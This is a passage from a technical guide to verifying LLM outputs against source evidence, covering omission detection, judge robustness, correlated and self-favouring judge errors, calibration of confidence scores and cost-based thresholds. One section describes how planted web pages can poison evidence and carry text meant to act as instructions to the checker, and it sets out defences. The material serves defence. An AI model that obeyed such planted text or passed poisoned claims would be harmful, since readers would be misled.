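Asking a judge whether anything is missing doesn't reliably reveal omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes that language models draft from recorded consultations. They took a complete note, removed, added or altered one fact, and measured how often a judge with the transcript scored the changed note below the original. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones, where guessing would give 0.5. Rewording the prompt, voting and automatic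 prompt optimisation mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged, without making the flags much more informative.

Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better. Running these as separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. The companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), reports that the single prompt did better on omissions graded critical, catching 58.9% of them.

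At these rates, a flag is useful but a pass is nearly worthless. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes lack a fact. The single prompt flags about 111 of them and 43 complete notes, so 72% of its flags are right. Of the 846 notes it passes, about 189 (22%) lack a fact, compared with 30% before any check. Both methods also fail when the note repeats the missing fact under another heading. The thresholds from the benchmark didn't carry over to notes from commercial products.

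Someone also has to decide which facts matter. Two frontier models grading the severity of the same details agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) instead trained a model on clinicians' summaries to predict which sentences of a record clinicians would include. Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 hospital admissions. The model found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of them confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. This method needs many trusted summaries, and the model will also learn to ignore what their writers habitually left out. A council would do better with a short list of required items, such as dates, deadlines and costs, which would catch the missing 30 June date.

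COVERAGE-TRACE instead replaces a fact in the source, for example 30 June with 15 July, and measures how much less probable the existing summary becomes. If the change has little effect, the summary probably omits the fact. Someone must still choose which facts to test. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on only 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries.

### Small changes of wording

A checker can also change its verdict when only the wording of a claim changes. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FactEval*, applied 17 kinds of small change to claims from FEVER, a large dataset of statements to check against Wikipedia, and left the evidence alone. They tested three language models without examples in the prompt, and BERT, an older and smaller model that they trained on FEVER. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

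| Change to the claim | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| "didn't" for "did not" | 47.6 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| Numbers written as words | 47.2 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 46.8 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.1 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Shuffled words | 35.7 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
| Symbols for letters, at the higher rate | 37.5 | 46.6 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

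The first three changes matter most for checking generated text, because generators rarely misspell words. Each lowered Mistral's and Gemma's scores by two or three points, but Llama's by about 10 and BERT's by about 12. Llama's drop was almost the same for all three changes, and so was BERT's. That is suspicious because the changes are unrelated, so something else about the altered test sets may have contributed.

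Some verdicts counted as failures were correct. In one of Mamta and Cocarascu's examples, swapping two digits changed the year in "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" to 1979. The label remained "supported", so the two models that correctly rejected the altered claim were marked wrong.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem steadier. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models compare claims with tables and figures from scientific papers. Polishing the claims' language rarely changed accuracy significantly. But a more cautious tone raised the estimated probability of support in every model, by 0.02 to 0.09 for claims that the evidence refuted. Some of that increase is reasonable, since "about 13%" is easier to support than "13%". Still, a generator that hedges more could get fewer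 flags without making fewer errors.

Changed numbers are a more serious problem. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), the accuracy of models with ordinary fine-tuning fell below 10% when an edit to a number reversed the correct verdict. The models had learned to confirm familiar-looking claims without comparing the figures. Training on such edits brought accuracy close to perfect, even for small models. However, the tests always supplied the right evidence and didn't cover date arithmetic or unit conversions.

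An operator can test for both weaknesses with 100 claims whose verdicts are known. Rewording a claim should not change its verdict, and changing "3 March" to "13 March" should reverse it. If the checker fails, retraining it on altered claims works better than adding them to the prompt. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on the symbol substitutions from 48.7% to 77.1%, whereas altered examples in Mistral's prompt helped with only a few kinds of change and made results worse on most of the others. Neither method protects against kinds of change that are missing from the examples.

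### Errors that the checker and generator share

Because libraries in its training data often waive late fees, a generator might write that borrowers won't have to pay them. A checker trained on similar text could accept the claim for the same reason, mistaking the loan extension for support.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions,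 at least one model gave the right answer.

Those models answered from memory. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used entailment, which is much closer to checking against evidence. Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

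The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which human annotators disagreed.

Besides sharing errors, judges can be more lenient toward text from their own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software can verify, such as "no commas". When a text failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass its own failing text, but it was 97% accurate on those tests, so it probably made this mistake rarely, whichever model wrote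 the text. A panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models that checked answers about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers overall, and the odds of accepting one were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the same model had produced it.

The preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges choosing between two answers gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. But *DistressBench* (2026), which scored replies to people in crisis, found no material family preference in Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick had seemed to favour its own family because it gave high marks to every model. Leniency evidently varies with the judge and the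 task, so an operator should measure it by testing the judge on wrong claims from several generators.

The obvious remedy is a checker from another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on problems with known answers and found that checking across families helped more than checking within one, and much more than self-checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much less benefit. They measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

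P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. In one set of probes on the models' activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that share to 9.8% and 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 6.3%, so improving one model's accuracy helps more than pairing models from different families. The measured rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another type of probe the cross-family rate was slightly higher.

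The two studies probably differ because Lu and colleagues had models check one another's answers, while Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of the models had written. A checker from another family can avoid favouring its own text but still share the generator's misconceptions. It makes sense to choose the most accurate checker, and to prefer one from a different family when accuracy is similar. The problem may also grow as generators improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect.

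Shared errors are hard to notice because they produce no flag and no disagreement. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no labels. The operator gives two checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "The library closes on 3 March" and "The library does not close on 3 March". Consistent evidence can't support both, so if both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. In three of the datasets, the test revealed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' answers, after correction for a tendency to say yes. The test misses cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one. People have to look for those by reviewing a sample of the claims that passed.

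### Evidence from a hostile source

Anyone who can write into the evidence can influence both the generator and the checker. If someone plants a page containing a promise of no late fees, the generator may repeat the promise, and the checker will find it in the evidence and pass it. A planted page can also contain text written in the hope that the checker will treat it as an instruction. A passed check therefore doesn't rule out a hostile source, even if the checker comes from a different model family, because it receives the same page.

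The most direct defence is to control who can add or change documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that LatentAudit would pass an answer that faithfully repeats poisoned evidence, and they suggest matching retrieved text to signed documents from trusted sources. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the text and compares it with the code that the publisher signed. A match shows that nobody has altered the text since the publisher signed it. It doesn't show that the publisher was right or honest, and a system that searches the open web can't require every page to be signed.

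The operator can also separate instructions from data by putting the evidence in its own marked field, telling the model to treat everything in that field as material to judge, and setting the software to accept only a fixed set of verdicts. The checker should have no access to tools or private files, so that a planted instruction can cause nothing worse than a wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts remain possible because a language model processes the instructions and the evidence as one sequence of tokens. This separation also doesn't help when a page contains a false claim rather than a planted instruction.

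Detecting a falsehood requires evidence from a source that the person behind it can't edit. Counting the websites that support a claim is not enough, because a convincing site can cost a few dollars a month, as the fake energy company's did. Official records are harder to manipulate but may not cover the claim. A company register would have confirmed that the firm existed but probably wouldn't have listed the 28 million barrels of storage it claimed.

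A verdict that depends on a single recent document is one warning sign. The operator can repeat the check, leaving out a different source each time, and send the claim to a person if removing one new page reverses the verdict. Many legitimate claims also have only one source, including everything in the library summary, so this is practical only where a mistake would be serious.

An attacker may also want the checker to reject a true claim. If the attacker plants a page that contradicts a safety warning, the checker could flag the warning, and a system that automatically deletes flagged claims would remove it.

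## Giving each segment a confidence score

A segment score is a number from 0 to 1 for a phrase, claim or sentence. It distinguishes a claim that the checker barely rejected from one it rejected outright, while a flag treats both the same. A score of 0.8 should mean there is an 80% chance that the evidence supports the segment, but many scores don't have this meaning because nobody has compared them with how often the evidence supports the segments.

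### Where the number comes from

Entailment models, decision models and some LLM judges attach a probability to each verdict. When the evidence has several passages, the system has to combine several probabilities into one. *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system that uses an entailment model as its checker, keeps the highest entailment probability, the highest contradiction probability, and the average entailment probability over the six best passages. The contradiction probability is useful when sources disagree. In the earlier example, where a notice changes the closing date on page 9, the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities would both be large, revealing the conflict.

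An operator can also ask a model to state its confidence. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". The stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often claims given that rating have been right.

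A third source is agreement among repeated judgements. If a judge assesses a claim ten times and accepts it eight times, the score is 0.8. This measures how consistent the judge is, so a judge that misreads the loan extension in the library notice the same way every time would give the promise of no late fees a score of 1.0.

Some methods instead measure agreement among the generator's own answers. Bouchard and colleagues had the generator answer each question several more times and averaged the probability that each new answer entailed the claim. Using more than five extra answers typically raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. But when Cherif (2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models in *HalluScan*, the models' answers varied more when they were right than when they repeated a common misconception, so Cherif had to reverse one of the scores.

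When text is checked against evidence, the score should estimate whether the evidence supports a segment, rather than whether the segment is true, but many published methods use a different target. *NOVA* (2026), for example, adjusts the confidence that models state when they answer from retrieved passages, and compares that confidence with whether the answer is correct. Scores fitted to correctness can be high for a true claim that the evidence doesn't contain.

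### Ranking and calibration

Calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, is separate from how well the scores rank claims. A checker that gives every supported claim 0.60 and every unsupported one 0.55 ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its scores are useless as probabilities. If 90% of claims are supported, a checker that gives every claim 0.9 is calibrated on average but can't help anyone find the unsupported ones. A good ranking is enough for a reviewer who works through the most doubtful claims first, but anyone who reads 0.8 as "80% likely" or multiplies scores together needs calibration.

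The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its claims that proved supported:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |average score − share supported|

Here is an invented example with 100 labelled claims in five bins:

| Score | Claims | Average score | Supported | Share supported | Gap |
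|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 15 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0–0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.10

Even with an error of only 0.10, someone who trusted the scores in the top bin would expect about 3 unsupported claims among the 60, when there are 9.

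The ECE also depends on the bins. With all 100 claims in one bin, the average score is 0.75, the share supported is 0.70, and the ECE falls to 0.05, because the scores that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Small bins can inflate the ECE by chance. Even if a checker is perfectly calibrated, a bin of ten claims scored 0.5 will show a gap of about 0.12 on average. An ECE from a few dozen claims is therefore a poor measure of calibration.

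Methods can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a low ECE alone is no reason to use a score. In Cherif's tests, a score based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varied had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but its AUROC of 0.527 was barely better than guessing. A score based on agreement among five answers had an ECE of 0.372 and a better AUROC, 0.638. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a more extreme case, in which a rescaling method brought the ECE down to 0.013 on one set of trivia questions while the AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance.

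### How well current scores hold up

Liu, Xue and colleagues also measured calibration in their comparison of decision models. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing each model's accuracy with its confidence, the probability it gave the label it chose, in ten bins. Averaged over their five kinds of error, ECE was between 0.083 and 0.136 for four of the decision models (jev, pplx, clef and d1), 0.187 for the fifth, gpt-6-luna, and 0.157 for the LLM judge, gpt-6-sol. All six models were overconfident on average. Their order stayed the same with other bins and with a correction for small samples.

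gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions and made 69% of its mistakes there. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.78, so its error rate among those confident decisions was still roughly 78% of its overall error rate. An operator who reviewed only the less confident decisions would leave most of the mistakes in place. clef was that confident in only 25% of its decisions, and 10% of its mistakes were among them, which makes its high scores more useful.

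gpt-6-sol may be poorly calibrated partly because it wrote its own probabilities, while the decision models returned theirs through their interfaces. But gpt-6-luna also returned label probabilities and had the worst ECE of all, so returning probabilities this way doesn't guarantee good calibration.

The averages probably make four of the five decision models look worse calibrated at checking text against a source than they were. The five models' ECE averaged 0.093 on that task, but gpt-6-luna's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.31, and a model's ECE can't be smaller than that difference. The other four must therefore have averaged about 0.04 or less. This is good calibration against RAGTruth's original labels, but a later relabelling suggests those labels missed many faults. The models also scored whole responses, so the test doesn't show how well they would score single claims.

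The confidence scores were moderately good at ranking correct decisions above mistaken ones. Given one of each, picked at random, a decision model was more confident in the correct one 67% to 73% of the time, averaged over the five kinds of error. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%, so a vendor's calibration figure is a poor substitute for a test on the operator's own documents.

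Some scores hardly vary. In HalluScan, 74% of the entailment method's suspicion scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0 regardless of the true label, and the method's ECE was 0.368. About 57% of the answers were wrong, so a program that gave every answer a score of 0.93 would have had almost the same ECE. Cherif attributes the bunching to entailment models giving high scores to any fluent text. But high entailment should lower the suspicion score in this method, so the cause is unclear. An operator can detect bunching without labels by plotting how often each score occurs.

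The size of the segment matters too. Bouchard and colleagues scored long answers from five models on two sets of topics, once by claim and once by sentence. A language model supplied the labels by comparing each unit with Wikipedia, but the scoring methods themselves used no documents. These are the ranges over the ten combinations of model and topic set:

| | Claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best method | 0.67–0.80 | 0.57–0.72 |
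| ECE, agreement with further answers | 0.10–0.17 | 0.13–0.22 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.06–0.28 | 0.26–0.49 |

Claims did better in every combination. Each sentence contained about five claims, so it had more ways to be wrong. While 65% to 79% of claims were correct, only 35% to 58% of sentences were. The models evidently didn't lower their stated confidence enough for sentences to reflect this. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because a second model agreed with 89% to 92% of the claim labels but only 82% to 85% of the sentence labels. Still, a system that displays one score per sentence would probably do better to score each claim and combine the scores.

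### Recalibrating on local data

If scores are consistently too high or too low, an operator can correct them with labelled examples. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic curve. In one common form, with *s* for the original score and σ for the same function as in the formula for probes, the corrected score is

σ(*a* × ln[*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] + *b*)

Other versions use *s* itself in place of the logarithm. The software finds the *a* and *b* that make the labelled outcomes most probable. A value of *a* below 1 pulls scores away from 0 and 1, which corrects overconfidence, and *b* shifts them all up or down. If each claim in the invented table is given its bin's average score, the fit gives *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.11. The curve then changes 0.95 to 0.84, 0.70 to 0.64 and 0.10 to 0.26. The ECE on the same 100 claims drops from 0.10 to about 0.02, but this overstates the improvement because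 the curve was fitted to those claims. A fair test needs other labelled claims.

Liu, Xue and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to diagnose overconfidence. The median slope, which corresponds to *a*, was 0.96 for clef and 0.36 for gpt-6-sol. With no shift, a score of 0.95 would become 0.94 for clef and 0.74 for gpt-6-sol.

Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. It sorts the labelled claims by score and finds the steps that best match the outcomes without giving a higher score a lower probability. Where the outcomes break that rule, it merges neighbouring groups. In the invented table, the share supported already rises with each bin, so isotonic regression on the five bins would return the same shares. If only one of the five claims in the 0.2–0.4 bin had been supported, that bin's share would be 0.20, below the 0.30 of the next lower bin. The method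 would merge the two bins and give both a probability of 4 ÷ 15, or 0.27.

Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can follow shapes that Platt scaling's logistic curve can't, but it also follows chance patterns in small samples. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, compared the two methods on a verifier that looks up claims about chemicals in reference databases. It scores each answer by the share of checked claims that pass. On a held-out half of the data (484 items), Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. Most answers contained few checkable claims, so the score took only a few values, and isotonic regression may have gained little from its flexibility as a result.

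The verifier's raw score was also better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in their own claims, with an ECE of 0.093 against 0.139 on the same 958 items. Recalibration improved the accuracy of individual predictions only slightly. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.121 to 0.111. Giving every item the overall success rate of 0.81 would have produced a Brier score of 0.154.

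The improvement is small partly because recalibration can't fix a poor ranking. Recalibrating scores with a rising curve never moves a claim above one that originally scored higher. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, rescaling cut the ECE on one dataset from 0.386 to 0.154 but left the AUROC, which measures ranking, at 0.794.

The labelled examples have to resemble the text that the system will score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits a separate curve for each dataset on its first 30% of responses. Cherif's experiments on cutoffs suggest that a mismatch can hurt performance. A cutoff chosen on questions that the models got wrong 93% of the time had an F1 of 0.06 on questions that they got wrong 2.5% of the time. Bouchard and colleagues lost at most 0.028 in F1 when they moved a cutoff for claims between their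 two topic sets, but those sets had similar error rates. On one of them, a cutoff that passed every claim would have had an F1 of about 0.85, as good as the tuned ones.

If the share of supported claims changes but the checker scores supported and unsupported claims as it did before, a recalibrated score can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the factor by which the overall odds changed. Suppose a score of 0.84 comes from data in which 70% of claims were supported, and an improved generator raises that share to 90%. The overall odds that a claim is supported rise from 2.33 to 9, a factor of about 3.9. Multiplying the score's odds of 5.25 (0.84 ÷ 0.16) by that factor gives about 20, which is a score of 0.95. A better generator tends to make subtler errors, which the checker may score differently, so recalibrating on new labels is safer.

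Operators who already have a labelled sample can reuse it if they weight the responses to match the full set of outputs. In the earlier example of testing on one's own outputs, annotators labelled 200 of the 970 flagged responses and 400 of the 9,030 unflagged ones. About 26% of the labelled responses were therefore faulty, compared with 10% of all responses, and a curve fitted to them without weights would make every score too low. Each flagged response should have a weight of 970 ÷ 200, or 4.85, and each unflagged one a weight of 9,030 ÷ 400, or about 22.6.

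### One score for a sentence or a summary

A reader may want a single number for a whole text. The three usual rules answer different questions:

| Rule | What it estimates, if the claim scores are calibrated | Twenty claims at 0.97 | Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The expected share of claims that are supported | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | An upper limit on the chance that all are supported | 0.97 | 0.30 |
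| Product | The chance that all are supported, if errors are independent | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The mean is almost the same for both texts, although the second has a claim that is probably unsupported. The mean suits an operator who wants to know how much of a text is sound, but not one who needs to know whether anything in it is wrong. The minimum exposes the weak claim but ignores the small doubts about the other claims, even though those doubts can add up.

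*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) splits a summary into claims, scores each claim by the probability GPT-4 gives to the word "Yes", and multiplies the scores. George and Stuhlmüller assumed the claims were independent "for simplicity". On HaluEval summaries, the method was 76.2% accurate with GPT-4, barely more than the 75.5% from a prompt that had GPT-4 reason about the whole summary.

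If a summary has twenty claims, each with a 0.97 chance of being supported, and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is supported is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Without independence, that chance can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97. It is 0.40 if no two claims are ever wrong together, since the 3% risks then add up to 60%, and 0.97 if the claims are always wrong together.

Errors tend to cluster in real text, because one bad passage or one hard question can spoil several claims. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews were unsupported, with about 13 claims per Overview. If errors were independent, 22% of Overviews (0.89¹³) would have every claim supported, but 41.9% did. Variation in length explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. When errors cluster, multiplying the segment scores overstates the risk that a summary contains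 an error.

Multiplying scores also magnifies small calibration errors. If claims that score 0.97 are supported 99% of the time, the product for twenty independent claims should be 0.82. If they are supported 95% of the time, it should be 0.36. The product also shrinks as claims are added (five claims at 0.97 give 0.86), so a fixed cutoff would penalise summaries that are long or that the splitter divided more finely. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, removes the effect of length, but it no longer estimates the chance that everything is supported.

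The product is especially sensitive to errors when the scores are only 0 or 1, as they were when George and Stuhlmüller used ChatGPT, which didn't provide token probabilities. A single false alarm then reduces the whole summary's score to zero. False alarms can be common. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on claims and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

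Bouchard and colleagues compared ways of combining scores and found that the simple mean did best overall. The geometric mean was competitive, while using the minimum lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But the comparison favoured the mean, because they defined a response's accuracy as the share of its units that were correct, which is what a mean of claim scores estimates. They suggest that the minimum may still be preferable in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

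An operator can estimate the chance that a whole summary is free of unsupported claims without assuming that its segments are independent. They can use the product or the minimum of the segment scores as a raw score, label a sample of whole summaries, and fit a Platt curve to the raw scores and labels. This takes more labelling, because every claim in each summary has to be checked, and the curve applies only to summaries of similar length.

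### Scores for the library summary

Suppose the 100 claims in the invented table came from the small trained checker that scored the library summary earlier. The Platt curve from that table gives:

| Claim | Raw score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| The library closes on 3 March for repairs | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| It will reopen in June | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| The county is paying £120,000 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
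| Borrowers will not be charged late fees | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The mean of the recalibrated scores is 0.63, or about 2.5 supported claims out of four. That is reasonable, since two claims are supported on the strict reading and three on the lenient one. The product of the scores is 0.12, so the summary probably contains at least one unsupported claim.

These scores are defensible as estimates for groups of claims that the checker scores similarly, but they are less convincing for the individual claims. The county's share follows with certainty from the notice, yet it scores below the reopening date, and recalibration can't change that order. Once someone has done the sum, the claim should score close to 1. If the annotators read "will reopen" in different ways, the reopening date's score of about 0.6 may reflect only their disagreement.

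The decimals also suggest more precision than 100 labels can provide. Only ten labelled claims had raw scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and another ten had scores below 0.2. One alternative is to divide the raw scores into bands and report how often claims in each band proved supported:

| Raw score | Labelled claims | Share supported | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bands: 0.8 and above | 60 | 85% | 74% to 92% |
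| Two bands: below 0.8 | 40 | 48% | 33% to 63% |
| Three bands: 0.8 and above | 60 | 85% | 74% to 92% |
| Three bands: 0.4 to 0.8 | 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |
| Three bands: below 0.4 | 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |

The labels justify two bands, because their intervals don't overlap, but with three bands the lower two intervals overlap heavily. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, those two intervals would shrink to about 50% to 62% and 26% to 41%, which would justify a third band. The 100 labels justify saying only that the library summary's closing date is probably supported and its other three claims need checking, including the county's share, which is a false alarm.

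*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* expresses confidence in words instead of numbers, rewriting the answer with hedging phrases that match its calibrated confidence. This is a drawback when someone will check the text against a source, because hedging changes the claim. "The library may reopen in June" is easier to support than the unhedged version, so the earlier score no longer applies.

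Numbers remain useful inside the system, where software sorts claims for review or combines their scores. Bands are better for display to readers if the labels can't support finer distinctions, although how people respond to either format is a separate question. The operator should still store the raw scores, which are needed to fit a new calibration curve later.

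## Deciding what happens to a flagged claim

A flag has no effect until the system acts on it. Suppose the checker has flagged the promise of no late fees in the library summary. The operator can choose from five actions, and the cost of each depends on whether the flag is right:

| Action | If the flag is right | If the flag is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole response | Readers avoid the error but lose the closing date too | Readers lose an answer that was entirely sound |
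| Delete the claim | The error goes and the rest stays | Readers lose a correct claim without knowing it |
| Rewrite the claim | The new version may be right, or wrong in a new way | A correct claim may become wrong |
| Send it to another checker or a person | The second check can confirm the flag, at a cost in time and money | The second check can clear the claim |
| Publish it with a mark | Readers see the error with a warning | Readers may distrust a correct claim |

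The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that correcting a claim and withholding it can both raise measured accuracy. If two of ten claims are unsupported, correcting both leaves ten supported claims out of ten, and deleting both leaves eight out of eight. Both answers are 100% accurate by this measure, but the second gives readers less information. A test of any action therefore has to report how much content survives as well as how many errors remain.

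Deletion works best when the claims don't depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that judging claims independently is adequate for biographies but fails for reasoning, where each statement depends on the ones before it. Even in the library notice, "the county pays half" means little if the cost of the repairs has been deleted. Blocking is safer when a partial answer could do harm, such as a list of medical instructions with a step missing.

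### Setting a threshold from costs

Let p be the chance that a claim is unsupported, which is 1 minus its calibrated segment score. Publishing the claim has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed error). Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Deleting is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

Suppose an unsupported claim costs the council £20 on average in complaints and refunds, while leaving out a correct claim costs £5 because someone phones to ask. Deleting a claim is then cheaper on average if the probability that it is unsupported is above 5 ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.2, so the system should delete any claim whose probability of being supported is below 0.8.

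A person who can settle the question for £2.50 adds a third option. Review is cheaper than publishing when p is above 2.50 ÷ 20 = 0.125, and cheaper than deleting when p is below 1 − 2.50 ÷ 5 = 0.5. With the recalibrated scores for the library summary, the expected costs are:

| Claim | Chance unsupported | Publish | Delete | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes on 3 March | 0.10 | £2.00 | £4.50 | £2.50 | Publish |
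| It will reopen in June | 0.36 | £7.20 | £3.20 | £2.50 | Review |
| The county is paying £120,000 | 0.40 | £8.00 | £3.00 | £2.50 | Review |
| No late fees | 0.64 | £12.80 | £1.80 | £2.50 | Delete |

Without a reviewer, the system would delete the last three claims, including the county's share, which is correct. In practice, the harm from an error also varies by claim. A wrong closing date makes people turn up when the doors are locked, while a wrong funding figure probably does the council very little harm, so an operator could reasonably set a stricter threshold for dates.

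The formula needs calibrated scores. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat scored claims from RAGTruth responses by an LLM judge's probability of "Yes" and compared the scores of 6,921 of them with the human labels. The last three columns below add up the cost of all mistakes, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed error as 4, 10 or 20:

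| Flag claims scoring below | Missed errors | False alarms | Cost (miss = 4) | Cost (miss = 10) | Cost (miss = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 254 | 1,098 | 2,114 | 3,638 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 171 | 1,549 | 2,233 | 3,259 | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 108 | 2,217 | 2,649 | 3,297 | 4,377 |

If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8. On these labels, 0.10 would have been cheaper than any other threshold that Mulakkayala and colleagues tried. An operator who has labelled claims can therefore skip the formula, add up the costs at each threshold, and confirm the best one on other labels. (RAGTruth's annotators missed many faults, so some of these false alarms may be correct flags, which would favour a higher threshold.)

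The same arithmetic applies to choosing between checkers. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 100 of them faulty, pplx misses about 32 and wrongly flags 29, while gpt-6-sol misses 6 and wrongly flags 259. If the system blocks every flagged response, gpt-6-sol is the better choice only when a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. If only 20 responses are faulty, a miss has to cost more than 49 times as much. In that case, if a miss costs £20 and a false alarm £5, gpt-6-sol's mistakes would cost about £1,435, compared with £400 for having no check.

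### Conformal filtering

An operator who can't put a price on errors may still want to promise that at least 90% of responses contain nothing unsupported. Conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, uses labelled responses to choose a threshold that keeps this promise. It works with any score, calibrated or not:

1. Collect *n* labelled responses. Split each one into claims, score every claim, and label it as supported or unsupported.
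2. For each response, find the lowest threshold that leaves only supported claims when the system keeps the claims scoring above it. This is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim. If a response has no unsupported claims, set its threshold below every possible score.
3. Sort the *n* thresholds from smallest to largest. With an error allowance of α, take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 responses and an allowance of 10%, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so take the 90th smallest.
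4. In each new response, keep only the claims that score above this threshold.

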